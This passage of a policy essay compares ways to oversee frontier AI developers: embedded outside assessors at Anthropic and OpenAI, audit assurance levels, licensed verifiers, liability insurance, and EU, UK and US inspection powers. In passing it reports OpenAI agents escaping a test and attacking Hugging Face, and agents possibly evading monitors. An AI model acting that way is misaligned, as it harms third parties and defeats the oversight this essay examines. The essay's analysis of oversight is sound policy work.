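Goodfire's task is the closest to interpretability research. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire could therefore improve detection at OpenAI while telling the public fairly little.

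### Employee-like access

Sam Altman had promised more than this. On September 12, after Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's terms differ considerably from those Apollo accepted at OpenAI.

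| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff inside | Six | Six |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
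| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Control over publication | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert. If Apollo finds the alert and the response in the logs, it can publish that evidence. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

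Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

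The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised, and the summer's events suggest that the difference matters. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have found the warning about the agents' message board in May, well before the attack. An assessor permitted to study only a different model or a later month probably would not have. But Apollo's work covers the company's internal use of its models, and no law required OpenAI to give outside assessors any access.

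OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly meet those commitments, but worries that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company can easily replace a voluntary promise with a weaker one, as Anthropic showed when it revised its promise to pause.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

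Even METR had to bargain for its terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. For its survey of four developers earlier in the year, METR had let the companies approve which non-public information it could disclose.

Since October 15, METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. NPR reports that one of them, on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Some people responded by calling for new regulation. Private assessors can therefore add to what the public knows, but METR couldn't impose the regulation these people wanted.

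Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison supports public oversight better than it supports Anthropic's scheme, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

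### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was actually fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni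 said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It adds that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange wouldn't be productive. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders haven't seen OpenAI's evidence, so it's hard to know who is right.

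The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, since METR is one of the four assessors. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders. This may be justified whichever account is true, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their phones for messages to assessors.

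Apollo's terms don't solve this problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't safely go to Apollo first to report a manager's mistake in confidence. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A legislature could go further and make it illegal to punish employees for talking to a regulator or a licensed assessor, which no contract between two organisations can do.

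### Who pays the assessors

METR is probably the best-funded nonprofit assessor. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, but OpenAI earned more than that each day at the rate the press reported in August.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens (the units of text that developers charge users for), according to METR's *Featured Research*. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR also refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and their employees. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts.

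A developer therefore can't threaten METR's income, but it can still threaten to withdraw the access METR needs for much of its work. Critics also object to METR's social ties. Some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has influenced many people in AI safety. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has questioned its connections to people and investors around Anthropic. These ties don't show that METR's findings are biased, but they make it harder for METR to reassure people who already distrust Anthropic, and a credible outsider is supposed to reassure those people too.

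Press reports on OpenAI's agreements don't mention what the other three assessors receive. Goodfire has a different potential conflict, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. That speaks well of Goodfire, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it.

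Private assessors can be short of staff as well as money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Assessors also have to protect what developers show them. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but six people with access to Anthropic's internal systems are a more attractive target.

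Governments could pay for private assessments without carrying out any themselves. This would make assessors less dependent on donors, who can lose interest, and on developers, who can ask for something in return. It would also give governments some influence over what the assessors study.

### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues want to turn these improvised arrangements into a profession. They propose that private auditors examine whole companies instead of single models, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in it.

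| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
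| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors therefore can't yet promise that a developer isn't hiding something important. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, while an assessment confined to one claim about one model would be unlikely to reach AAL-2, however good the work was. Publishing the level would help readers tell the two apart, since the word "embedded" could currently describe either.

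Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. An audit's conclusions would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, for example after a developer changed a model or its safeguards. A similar rule might have caught the late software change on the Boeing 737 MAX.

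The proposal is partly public. It includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report while the public saw only a summary. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which might gain work if governments adopted these ideas. But one might expect contributors with that interest to leave out a body that could put them out of business.

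Better rules for auditors won't solve the scientific problems with testing AI models. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the specific settings researchers use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to many interacting agents. A public body would face the same problems, so they are no reason to prefer either kind of assessor.

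### Licensed verifiers

Another way to combine private expertise with public authority is to license the assessors. The state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers meet them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two versions. In Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds accountable. Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

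Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance go out of date. They say private verifiers should set better standards and keep them current, because they are closer to the technology and have to compete. These are good reasons to want private expertise, and the shortage of skilled people in government is one of the stronger arguments that public oversight is redundant.

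Lawmakers have begun to act on the idea:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. These would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot that runs for several years. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely.
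- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers says the bill failed this session, but press accounts conflict, and one had it signed into law in September 2026.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

A bad certificate can do more harm under a liability shield like California's. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a certificate that cut the developer's share of the harm from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce its safety spending from $115 million to $35 million, unless the standard required more. The public would then depend almost entirely on the verifier. Connecticut's approach is safer in this respect, because a certified company can still lose in court.

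AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this worry is realistic, because the same audit firms reported more honestly once polluters stopped choosing and paying them.

A verifier that passes unsafe developers could lose its licence, which is meant to deter it from doing so. Whether this works depends on how likely the state is to notice. Suppose a verifier has four clients that pay equal fees, and one of them deserves to fail. If the verifier fails that client, the client moves to a more lenient rival and the verifier loses a quarter of its income. If it passes the client and the state finds out, it loses its licence and all its income. Failing the client is therefore the more profitable choice only if the state has more than a 25 percent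 chance of finding out.

For a verifier with n clients, the chance of losing its licence for wrongly passing a client has to be greater than 1/n. With 20 clients, anything above 5 percent would be enough. A verifier with only one client would lose all its income by failing that client, so the threat of losing its licence would give it no financial reason to do so. This is a problem for advanced AI, where only a handful of companies need verifying. If five developers each hired a different licensed verifier, each of those verifiers would be in this position. Competition between verifiers would make the problem worse, because a rejected developer could hire another one.

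A licensing scheme could avoid much of this by copying Gujarat's rules on how auditors were chosen, paid and rechecked. Verifiers would still be private and could bring expertise the government lacks. But an official would have to judge whether a verifier had done well. To do that, the official would need to understand the analysis or find someone independent who does.

### Would insurers make better referees?

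AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own capital if they underestimate the risk. A verifier, by contrast, collects its fee whether or not its certificate was right.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage. Its insurer needs a premium of at least $10 million a year to break even. If the insurer doesn't investigate the risk closely and charges $2 million to win the business, it will lose $8 million a year on average. It therefore has a reason to hire people who can examine the developer's models and monitoring, and to refuse cover if the developer won't let them in.

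This is an advantage over verifiers that developers pay, but a weaker one for rare disasters. The careless insurer in the example has about an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a claim (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Meanwhile, it would look more efficient than its careful rivals and might take their customers. The insurer can also go bankrupt, which brings back the judgment-proof problem that insurance was supposed to solve.

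Companies may also struggle to get insurance. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers don't want to cover them. They also recommend that governments buying AI require leading developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. That would test whether insurers can price these risks before a law makes every developer depend on insurance.

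Mandatory insurance suits harms that are common enough for insurers to learn from past claims, such as agents damaging other companies' computers. An insurer with its own money at stake may well handle those harms better than a government inspector would. But insurers have no past claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What each scheme leaves to government

The schemes give private assessors similar work but leave the government with very different amounts to do.

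| Scheme | Can a developer refuse? | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessments | Yes | Nothing, unless it chooses to fund assessors or protect staff who talk to them |
| White House Accord | Yes | Encourages companies to keep their promises |
| Connecticut's pilot | Yes, but it loses some help in court | Approves the verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | No, if it is among the largest | Licenses verifiers, compels developers to hire them and receives their reports |
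| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Depends on whether a law or a customer requires an audit | Approves the standards for auditors and sometimes receives full reports |
| Mandatory insurance | No | Sets the minimum cover and makes sure insurers can pay |

The power to compel is the hardest of these to replace. A developer with nothing to hide loses little by inviting METR in, but one that has cut corners can refuse, and the public then learns only that it refused. Developers can also decide what access to give. Even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls only for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

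Companies also risk more by lying when the law compels them to disclose information. Boeing faced heavy penalties for deceiving the FAA. A company that misled a private assessor would risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for breach of contract. It might accept that risk if the truth would delay an important launch.

A government could license private assessors, guarantee their access, pay them and read their reports, while leaving them nearly all the technical work, including the study of activations. But under the FRONTIER Act, for example, federal overseers would receive reports on risks that only a few hundred people may fully understand. If the overseers couldn't tell a thorough report from a superficial one, developers and their verifiers would soon learn that superficial ones were enough.

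## What can public bodies examine today, and how well would they do it?

To tell a thorough report from a superficial one, a government needs the legal right to examine the evidence behind it and staff who can understand that evidence. Few public bodies now have both. The European Union has the strongest legal powers to examine the insides of AI models but has only started to use them. The UK AI Security Institute has years of practice at testing models, but developers don't have to give it access.

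### What the EU can demand

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the milder of two powers, the power to request documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request can cover the records the Act makes developers keep and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. An official could use Article 91 to ask which interpretability tests a developer ran, but the answer would be the developer's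 own account.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can request access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, "including source code".

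The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This goes much further than access to source code alone, which is of little use without the weights. On paper it is also more than METR gets at Anthropic, where the company can withhold the model's architecture. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand everything just in case.

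The rules came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases, they let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual sales. On annual sales of $40 billion, the rate the press reported for OpenAI in August, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

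### What the Commission has done so far

In late August, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, one set went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including some in China. It covered security, testing by outside experts, and how the companies monitor their models after release. The other set covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that set went to about 20 companies, while Mondaq reports more than 30.

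On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

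She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, asking them more questions will only help up to a point, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and somebody would have to search the logs to find it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as late as January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information. The Commission's power to examine model weights is therefore still untested.

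The AI Act may also cover less than it appears to, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, not an escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

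*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would extend it to models a developer uses only internally. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which might gain work if the Act covered such models, but he also examines the objections, especially the research exemption. Until a court decides, a developer could reasonably dispute a demand for the weights of a model it has never released.

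### Who the Commission can send

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It also expects developers to hire outside evaluators, which Virkkunen describes as a legal duty for very capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act, and most leading Western developers except Meta have signed it, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations with its August requests.

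When the Commission chooses its own experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers, staff or resources. These rules are sensible in light of the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. But METR and Apollo have probably learned more about developers' internal systems than almost any other outsiders, and they did so under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules don't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between the most experienced assessors and the most independent ones.

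### Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot legally require a developer to give them a model. But OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave them surprisingly deep access for work on the companies' safeguards.

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company about it, while the Institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. A developer may be more willing to give access to a body that can help it fix faults and can't fine it.

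But the Institute could do nothing when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model first. A public body that can test models only when developers invite it has some reason to avoid annoying them, just as a private assessor does.

American states have begun to require AI developers to disclose information, mostly through documents. California's SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally and send the state quarterly summaries (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and reports to the state. Neither law gives officials a general right to inspect weights or activations.

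A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced model, and to hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request. Developers that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

| Power or arrangement | What it reaches | Can a developer refuse? |
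|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 91 | Documents and information | Not without risking a fine |
| EU, Article 92 | Internals, including weights | Not without risking a fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer offers, sometimes including reasoning traces | Yes |
| CAISI | Whatever the developer offers | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Documents | Not without risking a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Documents | Not without risking a fine |
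| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Internals, including weights and training data | Not if it becomes law |

### Models that the public never sees

Officials can't use a right to examine a model if they don't know the model exists. Developers use some of their most capable models internally before release, and some models, like GPT-6.1 Astra, never go on sale.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, including models that customers can also use. A definition limited to secret models would leave out a public model that was helping to build its successor.

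Existing rules require some reporting on internal use but don't specify what it should contain, so Charnock and colleagues propose a list. It covers what the models can do, what the developer uses them for, what safeguards apply, and who has access. Some items are quite precise, such as how long the models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the developer's training systems a human expert reviews. If models make 10,000 such changes a month and experts review 95 percent, 500 changes go in without expert review.

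Developers would have some reason to object, because revealing a large shift of computing power to internal research may give away a company's strategy and provoke its rivals into making the same shift. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence. They accept that the details could still alarm a regulator, but argue that developers benefit from finding dangerous practices early. This is the commercial case for safety again, and it has the same limit, because a developer that expects trouble from the regulator has a reason to describe its practices vaguely. The regulator would need to look at some of the underlying records to find out whether a developer had done so.

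### What the work would take

According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. That is four people for each of the roughly 10 companies that received the safety questions. Apollo is putting six people into OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. Doing the same at all 10 companies at once would take 60 people, not counting anyone to read documents or handle legal cases. Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds.

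The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about AI systems that escape control and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Most of the experts work in academia, so they are better placed to advise on an examination than to spend months conducting one.

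Britain started with more money, giving the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The Institute can therefore run its own experiments, a skill that regulators don't develop if they mainly read reports.

Low-level analysis also needs a lot of computing power. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. That makes a million activations per token, or 2 megabytes at 2 bytes each. Saving them all would take 200 gigabytes for one transcript of 100,000 tokens, and 260 terabytes for 1,300 such transcripts, the number METR and Redwood received. An analyst could save only some of the activations, but would have to run the model again to look at any others.

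Working on the developer's own computers is therefore much easier, and it avoids making another copy of the weights. However, it lets the developer see what the inspector is looking for. The EU's rules let the Commission order a developer to turn off any logging that would track the inspection. But logs also help to catch a spy or a careless inspector, so turning them off to keep the inspection secret would reduce security somewhat.

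The Commission also plans to test models in its own secure environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. If these environments hold the weights of several leading models, they will be an attractive target for hackers.

### Do governments have better incentives than companies?

Even a well-staffed public body might have the wrong incentives. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AI companies have poor incentives but argues that governments do too. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so officials have little reason to prevent it, but they have strong reasons to build military AI and protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. Tabarrok's example is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian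 power stations while racing to build bombs.

Tabarrok thinks even a successful campaign for regulation can backfire. In 1970, American environmentalists won a powerful law that requires environmental reviews of major federal projects, and it now delays wind and solar farms.

In the Commission's first requests, at least twice as many companies received questions about copyright as about safety. This seems to fit part of this argument, but the numbers would probably look similar even if the Commission cared more about safety, because the copyright rules apply to every developer of general-purpose models and the strictest safety rules apply only to a few.

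A commenter on the essay objected that companies care only about next quarter's profit, and Tabarrok replied that companies are better than governments at thinking ahead. A farmer about to retire still has a reason to protect the soil, because ruining it would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

This is a good answer to the charge that companies are short-sighted, but it doesn't deal with externalities. If the farmer's pesticides poison a neighbour's well and nobody can trace the cause, the farm will sell for just as much. An AI developer's share price can similarly fail to reflect harm to others.

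Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees with Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong, and thinks industry will probably capture the regulators. But he thinks the world would be in more danger without regulation. At a minimum, he proposes that developers report what their internal systems can do and publish their arguments for why those systems are safe. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that governments might be worse than companies at controlling AI. He also distrusts the idea that people must try something risky because the alternative looks hopeless.

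Ngo's worry applies mainly to governments that take over AI development or decide who may do it. An inspector who reads logs and publishes findings has far less power to make things worse. Abolishing the inspector also wouldn't stop a government from building AI weapons.

Public oversight adds least to a developer's own checks when governments and companies neglect the *same* harms. A hospital's patients aren't the developer's customers, but they vote, so a government has a reason to look for dangers to them that a developer might ignore. Foreigners and future generations have little influence over either governments or developers, so a public body could well miss much of the harm to them that a developer misses.

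### Capture, politics and leaks

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. It is a serious risk in AI because few people understand the technology, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Rules about past contracts help, but they can't stop an official from thinking about a future job. Publishing the findings helps more, because outside experts can then criticise a lenient report. A developer would also find it harder to capture public bodies in several countries than in one.

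Politicians might also use an inspector against companies they dislike. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The accusation is hard to dismiss entirely, because Virkkunen is responsible for both Europe's technological independence and the AI Act. She told TVN24 that the most important thing was to speed up work on European models so that Europe wouldn't depend on American and Chinese ones. An official with that aim could welcome an American developer's faults.

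Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the developer can ask to see the evidence. These safeguards make an invented accusation hard to sustain, but they do less to prevent selective scrutiny, because the Commission still decides which companies to examine closely.

Politicians can also change what a public body looks for. In 2025, the British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the British government said its institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. A permanent institute with a legally defined purpose would be harder to redirect, but politicians could still cut its budget, so this objection remains strong.

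Leaks seem more manageable. If a developer and a public laboratory each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen, the total risk is nearly twice that of the developer's copy alone. An inspector who works on the developer's computers adds less risk, though a dishonest or careless one could still reveal trade secrets. The Commission requires its experts to maintain proper security. But when journalists asked in the spring how it would protect any models it received, its spokesperson promised only to take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder.

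### Delay and cost

Public bodies are often slow, and the EU was slow in its first case. Nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and was less than two weeks from releasing GPT-6.2.

General-purpose models don't need EU approval before they go on sale, so the EU's slowness made its oversight less useful but didn't delay OpenAI. A law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could delay launches, which would harm customers as well as developers. The UK Institute published its account of its own testing incident within a week of the alert, so a public body can act quickly if it already has the records and staff.

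The cost is easier to defend. Suppose a public body costs $100 million a year and developers spend another $100 million a year helping it. If it guards against a disaster that would do $100 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, it would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of that disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. But a body that merely repeated developers' tests and found nothing new might not achieve even that.

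The objection about expertise is harder to answer. A public body can find faults by bringing different skills, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. But Virkkunen herself says that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them well takes talent and time. Governments have not yet shown publicly that they can use the study of activations to find faults that developers miss.

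### Three ways to build a public overseer

A government could set up a laboratory that repeats developers' analysis, an inspectorate that checks samples of it, or an agency that funds and licenses private assessors.

| Design | What it would duplicate | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | Much of the developer's staff, computing power and tests | Researchers and secure computers |
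| Inspectorate | A sample of the developer's tests | A complete list of models and tests, and power to see the records |
| Funder and licensor | Little analysis of its own, though private assessors may repeat each other's work | Enough skill to recognise a bad assessment |

The argument that public oversight is redundant applies best to the laboratory, unless the laboratory invents its own tests, as the UK Institute does. The laboratory's staff would also gain experience they couldn't get from reading reports.

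An inspectorate can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a developer reports 200 tests, and 10 of them have serious errors. An inspector who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. The developer doesn't know which tests the inspector will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

But the inspector can pick only from the tests on the list. If the developer never tested whether its agents could get around the monitor, or left out an internal model, repeating all 200 tests wouldn't reveal the omission. The inspector would also need to compare the list with computing records and talk to employees. The EU's whistleblower channel could help, because an OpenAI engineer who worries about speaking to Apollo might be more willing to use it.

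A licensing agency duplicates the least work and can use expertise that the government doesn't have. It still has to catch assessors who pass unsafe models, and in the earlier example of a verifier with four clients, it needed a more than 25 percent chance of catching them. To reach that, it has to recheck more than a quarter of the verifier's decisions if its own checks always find the fault, or more than half if they find it only half the time. With so few leading developers, a licensing agency that did this properly would need many of the same people as an inspectorate.
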